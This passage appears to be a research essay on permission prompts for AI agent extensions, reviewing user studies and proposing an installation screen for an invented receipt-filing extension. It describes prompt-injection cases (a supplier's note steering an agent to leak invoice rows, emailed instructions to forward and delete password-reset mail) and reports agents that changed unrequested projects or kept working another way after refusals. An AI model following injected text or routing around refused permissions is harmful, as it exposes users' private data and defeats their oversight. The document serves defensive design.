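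One reason is that most rules were set to "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent tries to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, most of the overreach came back to the user as a runtime prompt.

That explains why the rules didn't help. This group did worse than people who had no rules because its participants also approved a larger share of the prompts they saw. The 35 participants in the rules group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133 on the spot, so the assistant carried out 148 in total. If these participants had approved prompts at the same rate as the people who saw every action, about 95 overreach actions would have gone through, and the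 two groups would have blocked about the same share.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked them.

| Overreach action | User decides every action | Model reviews first | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
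| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Yan could not determine why the rules group approved more. Part of the difference arose because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts for it, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. But that can't explain all of it, because the rules group let more overreach through even when the automatic blocks are counted. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt they had dealt with safety and treated the later prompt as a formality, but testing that guess would need a separate experiment.

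The choices about private information are the hardest to defend as sensible caution. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything legitimate. Ten people chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Participants didn't know in advance what would come up, and someone who might need the assistant to look something up has a reason to keep the option open. But people also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never do something, then set an "ask" rule and received a prompt about it. They approved 24 of these prompts.

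Some approvals were reasonable, because Yan counted any action the assigned task didn't call for as overreach, even if the participant welcomed it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which many travellers would consider helpful. The 74% approval for reading private messages is harder to explain this way. The money and messages weren't real, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own.

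In the model review group, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three legitimate ones. People in that group therefore saw the same seven prompts as those who decided everything, with eight fewer harmless prompts around them. They blocked no more overreach than the others did, but fatigue had little time to build up in a session of about eleven minutes.

The average participant who wrote rules answered 10.9 prompts instead of 18. But including the time spent choosing rules, they spent 129 seconds on decisions, compared with 142 seconds for people who decided every action, a difference that could be due to chance. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor measure of how well a permission screen protects users.

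### Four screens for the same decision

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment that varied what people saw on the approval screen, whereas Yan gave every group the same description of each action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half about harmless requests and half about requests that would break a restriction the user had set, for a total of 960 decisions.

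In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has little reason to refuse.

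The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether this broke the restriction.

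| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the short description to 39 with the full log. With the log, the median decision took more than twice as long, and people rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also refused 15 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 with the short description.

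Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals again, from 39 to 29 out of 120 decisions, and saved about five seconds per decision. But the drop in approvals could be due to chance. A gap of ten would be within the normal range of variation even if a different person had made each decision. Each group had only 20 people, so a few unusually trusting volunteers could produce much of the gap. After allowing for this, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The screen probably reduces unsafe approvals, but the experiment can't rule out that it has no effect. They did not register their analysis in advance, and describe it as exploratory.

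Refusals of legitimate requests matter more than the table suggests, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only ten requests in a thousand were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, switching from the short description to the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. That would be worthwhile to prevent leaked client files, but probably not to prevent misplaced receipts. People who rarely see unsafe requests would probably also pay less attention, so they could approve more of the unsafe requests and refuse fewer of the legitimate ones than these figures suggest.

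The consequence statement gave no advantage over the log when a violation depended on several earlier steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each format. One sentence may be too short to convey a long chain of steps, though Receipt Filer's combination of reading and sending is much simpler.

In a separate test without volunteers, the software that produces these statements also blocked actions that it judged to be violations or could not assess. One agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 malicious runs without blocking and in six with it. With blocking, the agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so their percentages aren't comparable, but people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best screen.

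### Sharing more than a task needs

People also agree to hand over data that an agent doesn't need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool to do a job, such as booking a flight. They could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five of the questions, the assistant also presented data that the job didn't require.

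The researchers first asked participants about their privacy attitudes to put them on their guard, and every permission question warned that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Even so, 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and nobody's choices always matched the researchers' own list of what each tool needed.

People were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive. About 46% of the time, they withheld Social Security numbers even from jobs that required them. But when a job didn't need the name of a Slack workspace, they shared it anyway in 89% of cases, probably because they weren't sure what it was for. The translator has the advantage of knowing what is in the receipts folder. "Environment variables" would be much more like the workspace name.

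Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought the job needed it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it didn't. Wu and colleagues interpret the first figure as people believing an agent that is wrong. The difference suggests that an installation prompt could help most by making clear which data a job needs. The translator is far more likely to refuse access to her whole mailbox if she can tell that filing receipts doesn't require it. But the second figure means that some users would grant unnecessary access even if they knew this.

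The researchers then tested whether a model could make these choices for people. Using each person's earlier answers and those of similar people, the model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When limited to high-confidence predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the requests.

These results overstate how well the model predicts people's choices. The test included only answers of "always" or "never", leaving out cases where people wanted to decide again next time. About 69% of the remaining answers were "always", so predicting "always" every time would have been as accurate. Without a record of a person's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Across all the requests it answered, the model wrongly predicted "share" for 15% of those the person had refused.

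A model that predicts people's choices won't necessarily make good ones. If it learns from people who share too much, it will share too much on their behalf. It would also have difficulty with a newly installed extension, because the translator has probably never answered a question about a receipt tool.

### What software practitioners consider

Programmers and other software practitioners have much more experience with agent permissions than the people in these experiments. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Participants volunteered, many through professional contacts and online communities, and reported their own habits, so the percentages are rough.

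Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Many look for one particular detail, such as the file name. They pay more attention when a request seems dangerous. About three quarters check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected.

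Nearly all participants (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. About two thirds were less likely to agree if a request didn't fit the task. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information.

By that standard, most of these practitioners would refuse Receipt Filer. But the question was about agents in general use at work, and the survey had no option like "one folder of receipts". Bounded access and email both matter to them, and the results don't show which would matter more when a request involves both.

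The percentages are a poor guide to what people do on a busy day. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline had stopped reading requests altogether. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" on twenty similar requests may want the twenty-first to go through, or may only want the questions to stop. This ambiguity is a problem for any system that learns from past choices, including the one Wu and colleagues built.

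Approving access also didn't mean approving everything the agent did with it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued the task in a different way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was complying with the refusals.

When the researchers asked what would help, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. An enforced installation permission would offer something close to that.

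### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts in its programming agent, which is the most widely repeated number about agent permissions. A more recent Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Both articles present these numbers as a reason to let a language model review most actions instead of the user.

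An approval rate alone can't show carelessness, because it depends on how many requests deserved approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who denies 30 at random also approves 97%, but approves about 29 of the dangerous ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, somebody has to know which requests were dangerous.

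Anthropic acknowledges that most of its prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But this comparison has the same weakness. Someone may see no danger in a plan but reject it because it solves the wrong problem or could be shorter. The rejections do show that people read plans closely enough to have objections.

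A better test includes a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who thought they were in a coding study, and in each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

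This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it has limitations. Anthropic designed the test and used it to argue for its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't harm anything of theirs, and people paid to finish a coding session may hurry through prompts they would read at home. Even if real users caught such commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

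Claude Code users also grant broad permissions to avoid prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Most of Yan's participants, by contrast, asked to be consulted. The two groups differ in technical background, and Yan's participants chose their rules before seeing any prompts, while Claude Code users usually choose after seeing many. A new user of Receipt Filer might ask for a prompt every time, then grant far more a month later to stop the interruptions.

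### From approving an action to installing an extension

In every study above, people judged requests partly by whether they fitted a task already under way. Practitioners rely heavily on this, and Yan's definition of overreach depends on it, because an action can only exceed a request that someone has already made. At installation, the translator has no task under way and can judge only by the publisher's stated purpose. The translator may therefore notice a request for command-line access but miss one for slightly more mail than Receipt Filer needs.

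The lack of a task also helps, because the user is less likely to approve something just to keep work moving. Most people install extensions far less often than they approve actions, so the decline that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts may not apply. But the testers did badly even at the start of a session, and most people ignored Android's installation screen, so showing prompts rarely won't be enough to make people read them.

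Permission granted at installation also lasts. Someone who wrongly approves a lounge pass loses $25, but someone who wrongly gives an extension access to her whole mailbox may expose years of messages, including future ones. Error rates from runtime studies therefore can't be applied to installation as if each error did the same harm. A modest improvement in what people notice at installation could prevent more harm than the same improvement during a task.

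An approval rate that might be reasonable for routine commands could also be reckless for installations. Pandey and colleagues cite an automated analysis of 31,132 skills in which about one in twenty showed signs of malicious intent. If the same proportion of the skills people consider installing were malicious, a user who accepted 97 of every 100 would accept at least two malicious ones. The actual proportion is unknown, since automated analysis raises false alarms and people don't choose skills at random.

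Yan's categories are the closest thing to a test of installation permissions, because one installation decision also covers many actions. The categories were very broad. "Spend money", for example, covered both the airport ride the user wanted and a lounge pass nobody had requested. With a category like that, "allow" lets in unwanted actions and "never" blocks useful ones, so "ask" is a natural choice. People might be readier to give a definite answer about a narrower permission, such as saving files in one folder, because it leaves much less to worry about. Yan suggests testing narrower rules, but so far nobody has. Narrower rules may not change this, since most people chose "ask" for the private information category even though neither action in it was part of the task.

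Wu and colleagues argue that permissions granted at installation suit agents poorly, because an agent often works out what it needs only while doing the job. They accept that installation permissions can still work for connecting accounts. Their argument holds for a general assistant, which may need a passport number one day and a shopping list the next, but much less for Receipt Filer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that users may tire of approving skills' permissions and grant too much, as happens on phones. This warning is based on experience with other systems rather than measurement.

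The finding most likely to hold at installation is that exact facts protect people better than a short description. It doesn't depend on timing, and the gain in the four-screen experiment was large. The benefit of stating a combined consequence is less certain, even at runtime. Yan's results are also a reason not to count an "ask me each time" button as a safeguard, since the protection depends on what the user does weeks later, while busy with something else.

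The translator may not be asked to approve the agent's request at all. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have used automatic review by default, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If other hosts do the same, the installation prompt may be the only permission question she ever answers about Receipt Filer.

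## How should the installation prompt be designed?

People in the Privacy Facts experiment spent about three seconds on Android's permissions. If the translator gives the installation prompt the same amount of time, she will read perhaps a dozen words, so the top line of the list has to be useful even if she reads nothing else.

Here is a full screen for Receipt Filer in an invented host called Desk Agent. Before the screen appears, Desk Agent verifies the signed manifest and lets the translator pick a mail folder. The text assumes Desk Agent enforces every permission and applies the same limits to the whole agent while it files receipts.

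```text
Install Receipt Filer?
Publisher: Example Bookkeeping Ltd (name checked by the store)

IF YOU INSTALL IT, RECEIPT FILER CAN:

Send anything in your "Receipts" mail folder to books.example
  A fake receipt could trick it into sending messages you
  want to keep private.

Contact books.example at any time without asking you again
  Desk Agent can't get back what it sends.

Read every message in your "Receipts" mail folder, old and new
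  For example: "Your train ticket to Lyon"

[ ] Save new files in Documents/Receipts (optional)
  You can undo this.

DESK AGENT BLOCKS:
Everything else, including your other mail, other websites
and commands on this computer

DESK AGENT CAN'T CONTROL:
What books.example does with your data, or whether the
amounts are correct

FROM THE PUBLISHER (not checked by Desk Agent):
"Never type out a receipt again."

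[Cancel]   [Install]
```

A vague prompt would be much shorter:

> Receipt Filer needs access to your email and files.

That sentence would also be true of an extension that copied her whole mailbox and deleted her documents. It doesn't mention a website, although sending data out is the riskiest thing Receipt Filer does. "Needs" also makes the request sound like a technical requirement, when it is only what the publisher asked for.

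A model might write something friendlier:

> Receipt Filer finds receipts in your email and sends the totals to your accounting site. It uses only what it needs.

This version is the most pleasant of the three to read and explains the job best. But like the earlier one-sentence summary, it leaves out the folder on her laptop, and no software enforces the promise "only uses what it needs". "The totals" is also too narrow, because the permission lets Receipt Filer send whole messages.

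Desk Agent's fixed software can produce every line of the longer screen from something it has verified or can label as unverified.

| Line on the screen | Where it comes from | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The signing key, which the store has matched to a company | Tells her who checked the name |
| Send anything in "Receipts" to books.example | `mail.read(Receipts)` together with `net.egress(books.example)` | Neither permission alone shows that her mail can leave the laptop |
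| Contact books.example at any time | `net.egress(books.example)` | Corrects the belief that a second question will follow |
| Read every message, old and new | `mail.read(Receipts)` | The permission covers future mail too, and a real subject line makes it concrete |
| Save new files | `fs.write.rev(~/Documents/Receipts)` | "You can undo this" comes from the ending `.rev` |
| Desk Agent blocks | Everything the manifest leaves out | Many Android users thought apps could do things that weren't on the list |
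| Desk Agent can't control | A fixed sentence for any extension that sends data to an accounting site | Enforcement ends where the data leaves the laptop |
| From the publisher | The description in the package | Quotation marks and a label separate it from the host's own statements |

### Wording and layout

Showing exact limits has the best experimental support of any design choice for the installation prompt. In the four-screen experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the exact file and recipient. Android users also understood narrow permissions better than broad ones.

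TLSNotary, a browser extension for proving facts such as a bank balance to someone else, involves two permission prompts, one broad and one specific. When a user installs it, Chrome warns that it can "read and change all your data on all websites". The warning is accurate, because the extension has to work with any site that one of its plugins might need. Before a plugin runs, TLSNotary shows a screen listing every host and path the plugin may access. A plugin that proves how many followers someone has might list a single address at api.x.com. The extension checks each request for a proof against this list, and a plugin without a list can't request proofs.

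That list is far more informative to a programmer. The translator would learn little from a path like `/1.1/users/show.json`, however exact. She needs limits she can recognise, so Desk Agent shows her the name of her own folder and the subject of a message in it.

The evidence for stating consequences is weaker. Resource names alone confused many Android users, but the benefit of a consequence statement in the four-screen experiment could have been due to chance. *Capabilities and Consent*, the documentation for the Twitch viewing application StreamNook, has a good example. Its line about the user's login token includes the sentence "With it, this plugin can act as your Twitch account." Someone who has never heard of a token can understand that. The statement is also true of every plugin with this permission, so fixed software can display it without predicting how a particular plugin will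 use the token.

Salerno and colleagues conclude from their work with software practitioners that people also care whether an action can be undone and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The two remarks on Receipt Filer's screen about undoing actions address the first concern, and a log of what the extension has sent would address the second.

Putting the gravest permission first takes judgement, and the order needs some basis other than the host maker's opinion. Researchers ranked phone permissions by surveying 3,115 smartphone users about severity, and a host's maker could do the same for agents. Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions* instead sorts permissions into alert levels and classes access to all the data on a computer as a "high alert". Most lines on an agent's screen might get that label, as they would under SkillGuard's levels. StreamNook emphasises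 only the line about the login token.

Permissions that the host can't enforce need different wording. If a StreamNook plugin makes its own connections, the dialog includes the sentence "StreamNook does not see or control this traffic." If a plugin declares that it makes none, the line begins "Declares that", because the host can't confirm it. This wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily miss the word "Declares". Desk Agent therefore puts what it can't control under a separate heading, although nobody has tested whether that helps.

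Some hosts couldn't show the "Desk Agent blocks" part. Phials' *Community plugin trust model* explains that the application's permissions control access to its own functions but don't sandbox plugins, so installing a plugin means trusting all of its code. According to Red Hat (2026), scripts in Claude Code plugins run with the user's full permissions, and hooks can run shell commands at the start of every session. If Desk Agent worked this way, the screen should open with "Receipt Filer can do anything you can do on this computer." Listing three permissions underneath would only distract from that warning.

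In the study of Android explanations, an unverifiable promise about personal data made people more likely to approve. That is a reason to keep the publisher's text away from the permissions, but experiments don't show where to put it. Desk Agent puts it last, so that the translator reads the permissions before any reassurance. Future studies could test whether the label and position reduce the effect of such promises.

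### Refusing one permission, and approving a new one

Receipt Filer can send amounts to the accounting site without saving copies on the laptop, so the translator can refuse permission to save copies and still install the extension. Desk Agent leaves the box for that permission empty so that a user who overlooks it grants less access. StreamNook's design allows separate choices like this by giving a plugin only the permissions that its manifest requests and the user has approved. The experiment with cookie notices offers some indirect support for separate choices, but nobody has shown that they lead to better decisions about agent extensions.

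The manifest needs a way to mark a permission as optional, which Metere's format lacks, and the extension has to cope with a refusal. cleat's *Permissions*, part of the documentation for a program that connects to remote computers, describes one approach. If a plugin tries to show a notification without having declared that permission, nothing happens and the program logs the failure. That's fine for a notification, but if a save failed the same way, the translator might assume for months that she had copies of her receipts, so Desk Agent should tell her when it blocks one.

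When version 2 adds a currency site, the screen needs only what is new:

```text
Update Receipt Filer?

NEW IN THIS VERSION:

Send anything in your "Receipts" mail folder to rates.example
  A fake receipt could trick it into sending messages you
  want to keep private.

Contact rates.example at any time without asking you again
  Desk Agent can't get back what it sends.

[Update without this]   [Update and allow]
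```

To produce this screen, Desk Agent has to generate the sentences for the complete new set of permissions, including those that describe permissions in combination, and then show the sentences that weren't there before. Comparing the old and new lists of permissions isn't enough. A code library documented on docs.rs does this comparison to find the websites, file paths and environment variables that a new version requests for the first time, and whether it has started to request shell access. For Receipt Filer, the comparison would find rates.example but miss that her mail could now be sent there, because the permission to read mail isn't new.

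When an update changes an extension's permissions, Phials asks the user to approve or decline the whole new set, and even a removed permission can trigger a review. This keeps old permissions in view, but the translator would have to find the new permission among familiar ones. Showing only the changes seems better for someone who reads the prompt for three seconds. This too is a judgement, since none of the experiments covered updates.

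### How a permission becomes a sentence

A fixed table is predictable, but one with few sentences hides differences.

Five permissions in Google's list for Chrome extensions produce the warning "Read and change all your data on all websites." One lets an extension capture a tab, and another lets it control the browser's proxy settings, which determine where web traffic goes. These abilities are very different, though a user might reasonably worry about them equally. The permission for cookies has no warning of its own.

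StreamNook's table is deliberately coarse so that people without technical knowledge can follow it. Four kinds of event share the line "Knows which channel you are watching", because separate lines would look almost identical. A plugin notified only when a stream starts therefore gets the same line as one notified of all four. Desk Agent avoids most of this problem for Receipt Filer by naming the exact folder and website in each sentence.

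A table works only if the manifest uses the table's terms. Many existing tools have no permission list, only a name, a description and a specification of their inputs. A language model could infer from these what to tell the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tests this approach separately from its experiment with people.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and had three people label 120 of them by what each tool does (such as reading, deleting, sending or spending), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. Its set of actions matched the human labels exactly for 69.0% of those tools, and it got the main action right for 90.0%.

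Simpler methods did worse. The comparison below covers all 120 tools, including the 20 that Yan used to refine the instructions, so the model's score is slightly inflated.

| Method | Every action correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Look for words such as "delete" in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Assign a broad level (read, write or administer) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
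| Copy the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

On a permission screen, a 69% exact-match rate would mean that about three tools in ten had a missing or unnecessary line. In about two of those three cases, the main action would be right, which makes the mistake harder to notice. For example, the screen might show that a tool reads receipts but omit that it also emails a copy to a bookkeeper. For an extension with three tools, all three descriptions would be right only about a third of the time, assuming that each tool was as difficult as those in the test and that errors were independent.

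Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary extensions may be easier to label. When Yan simulated a rule that blocked one kind of action, errors in the model's labels caused it to miss 14% of the tools it should have blocked and to block 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user about low-confidence results reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

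The labels could also change between runs. Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different sets of actions on different runs. Two people installing the same extension could therefore see different permissions. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time.

None of these tests included a publisher trying to mislead the model, and the human labellers saw only the tool's description. Even perfect agreement between the model and the labellers would therefore show only that the model had interpreted the publisher's description correctly. The model is more useful earlier in the process, where a store could use it to flag tools whose descriptions mention sending data but whose manifests don't.

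### Permissions that are riskier together

Receipt Filer's screen has a combined line for reading and sending because together they let private mail leave the laptop. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) adds a third element, exposure to text that an attacker might have written. An agent that has this exposure, access to private data, and a way to send information out is especially dangerous, because the attacker may be able to use the text to direct both the reading and the sending.

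Email alone supplies two of the three elements, because it is private and anyone can write to the user. In Willison's example, someone emails the assistant instructions to forward password-reset emails and then delete them. Receipt Filer has all three elements with only two permissions, so a program that only counted permissions would miss the danger. The table of sentences therefore has to record that email contains both private data and text from strangers.

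Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely, which would mean not installing Receipt Filer. That's safest, but enforced limits make the risk smaller than in an agent that can contact any address. Someone who sends the translator a fake receipt can reach only the messages in one folder and can send them only to books.example. The attacker would then need an account at that site, or some other way into it, to collect them. A warning at the top of the screen seems more proportionate than a refusal to install.

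Existing permission lists handle combinations in a more limited way. In Chrome, the "sessions" permission triggers a warning only when an extension also requests browsing history or tabs. According to older Google documentation, the tabs warning disappears if the extension also requests access to all websites. Dropping a warning is reasonable when a broader one already covers it, but neither rule produces a warning that data can travel from one permission to the other.

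The dangerous elements can also come from different extensions. Willison points out that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and that vendors can do nothing to protect those who do. Suppose the translator already has one extension that reads web pages and another that reads her client files, and she now installs a third that posts messages, whose own manifest looks harmless. If the host lets all three work in the same task, it should base the combined warning on all of them and name the older two. This isn't necessary if the host keeps each extension's work separate.

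### When not to ask

Every extra question uses up some of the attention that the important ones need. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask for Permission*, therefore treat an installation warning as a last resort. They propose choosing a method for each permission as follows:

1. If the user can easily undo the action, or abuse would be merely annoying, grant the permission automatically and keep a record.
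2. If the user normally starts the action, or can change it before it happens, build the permission into that step.
3. If the action can wait for an answer, ask when it comes up.
4. If it must work without the user's immediate approval, ask at installation.

Under these rules, 55% of 83 smartphone permissions could be granted without asking the user, and 23% could become part of an ordinary step. Another 16% needed a runtime prompt, and only 6% needed an installation warning. A check of 20 popular iPhone apps found that users would see an average of one runtime prompt for every four apps. This was a design exercise, and the resulting system wasn't tested with users.

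Receipt Filer's screen would be shorter under these rules. It might not need to ask about saving a file, since the host can remove the file again. Desk Agent still makes saving optional, because being able to undo a change helps only if the translator notices the change. Contacting books.example belongs on an installation screen, since Receipt Filer may run while she is away from her desk.

The mail folder fits the second rule. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed building permission into things the user does anyway, instead of relying on manifests or interruptions. In a photo chooser, for example, picking two photos also gives the app access to those two. The operating system has to draw the chooser, or an app could trick the user into picking something else. When the translator selects "Receipts" from Desk Agent's list of mail folders, she limits access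 to that folder and doesn't have to check whether the publisher guessed the right one.

This works less well for later actions that the user doesn't start. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, extends the idea to agents by treating a task as permission for only the operations it implies. A request to transfer $100 to Bob would authorise that transfer, but not transfers in general. Task-based permission can't replace a standing permission for work the translator hasn't requested yet.

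Narrow defaults also reduce the number of questions. Desk Agent can install an extension with very little access and ask for more when something fails. In *AC4A*, the screen then shows only the missing access, so the user doesn't have to approve a broad permission to fix a small problem. The drawback is that the later request interrupts the user, who may be in a hurry.

Reviewers and administrators can spare users some questions. According to Cursor's *Marketplace security*, its staff manually review every plugin before listing it, and an organisation's lists of allowed and blocked servers still apply after installation. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a maximum set of permissions for each role and a policy that forbids certain combinations. With one rule, an administrator could ban combining access to private data with outside communication, so employees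 would not have to recognise the danger themselves.

The translator has no administrator, so the store or the host's maker would have to do this for her. A reviewer can find malicious code far better than she can, but doesn't know that one client's name is confidential or that she keeps medical bills in the same folder as her receipts.

### Do prompts just shift the blame?

A company could build a risky extension system, add a permission screen that few people read, and say the user agreed when something goes wrong. Willison's advice to avoid the dangerous combination is sensible for now, but a translator, for example, would need a security engineer's expertise to follow it.

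Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend towards either frequent prompts or automatic review with little transparency. None of the 21 proposals they surveyed fully combined low user effort, formally defined permissions and predictable enforcement. Twelve were designed to reduce what users had to specify, and twelve had predictable enforcement.

Installation prompts should ask users only about things they can judge. A translator installing an extension can't tell whether a script is malicious or whether a sandbox works, so the store and the host's maker should answer those questions. She does know whether she uses books.example and what she keeps in her receipts folder. A prompt limited to such matters gives her a real decision, provided she can refuse part of the request and the host enforces her answer.

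Her answer should also cover only what the screen showed her. She hasn't consented to Receipt Filer contacting any other site, so if it does, the host has failed. The consent record identifies the exact sentences she saw, so it can be used as evidence against the host's maker as well as against her. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. By that standard, permission to send receipts doesn't make her responsible when the agent sends the wrong ones.

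Yan's participants felt in control even under the design that protected them least, so users' sense of control does not show that a design protects them. Some people will click through even a good screen, so narrow defaults and enforcement have to protect users who read nothing.

### A working preview and a way to compare designs

Parts of this screen already exist in cleat, an ordinary program rather than an AI agent, whose users can install plugins from a marketplace or a web address. Before they click "Install", a preview shows every permission the plugin declares, exactly as the manifest gives it. If an update adds a permission, the preview shows the difference. Users can withdraw a permission later from the plugin's details. For marketplace plugins, a maintainer reviews the files first, and the program rejects any download whose hash doesn't match the reviewed version.

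Even a well-designed preview is of little use if the permission system covers too few of a plugin's abilities. cleat recognises only one permission, for notifications, but its plugins can also run commands and read files on the remote computer the user has connected to. The preview might therefore state that a plugin wants to show notifications while leaving out its most powerful abilities. The program's release notes mention a "capability scan" for plugins installed from a web address, which may reveal more.

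If a plugin's manifest lists a permission that cleat doesn't support, cleat loads the plugin anyway and marks the permission as unrecognised. This keeps plugins compatible with older versions of cleat, and the unrecognised permission grants the plugin nothing. The same approach would be riskier on an agent host that enforces permissions less strictly.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) offer a test system for comparing designs before people use them. One part is an agent that lets researchers plug in different ways of handling permissions. The other runs the agent through set situations and evaluates the results automatically. The team tried six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three simulated users answering the questions.

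User input could considerably improve privacy and security in these tests, and help from a model could reduce the effort. No design was best in every case, and the results depended on whether the simulated users got tired of answering. To show why a person's answer matters, Brigham and colleagues describe an agent that receives an email asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell.

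Janus concerns permissions while an agent works, but researchers could adapt the method to installation. They could show the same simulated users the vague prompt, the model-written prompt and Desk Agent's screen, each for an honest Receipt Filer and for one that requests the whole mailbox. One simulated user might read only the top line, and another might accept anything with a familiar name. This would quickly expose a screen that hides an important permission in its last line. Researchers would still have to watch real people install something to find out how many stop at the top line.
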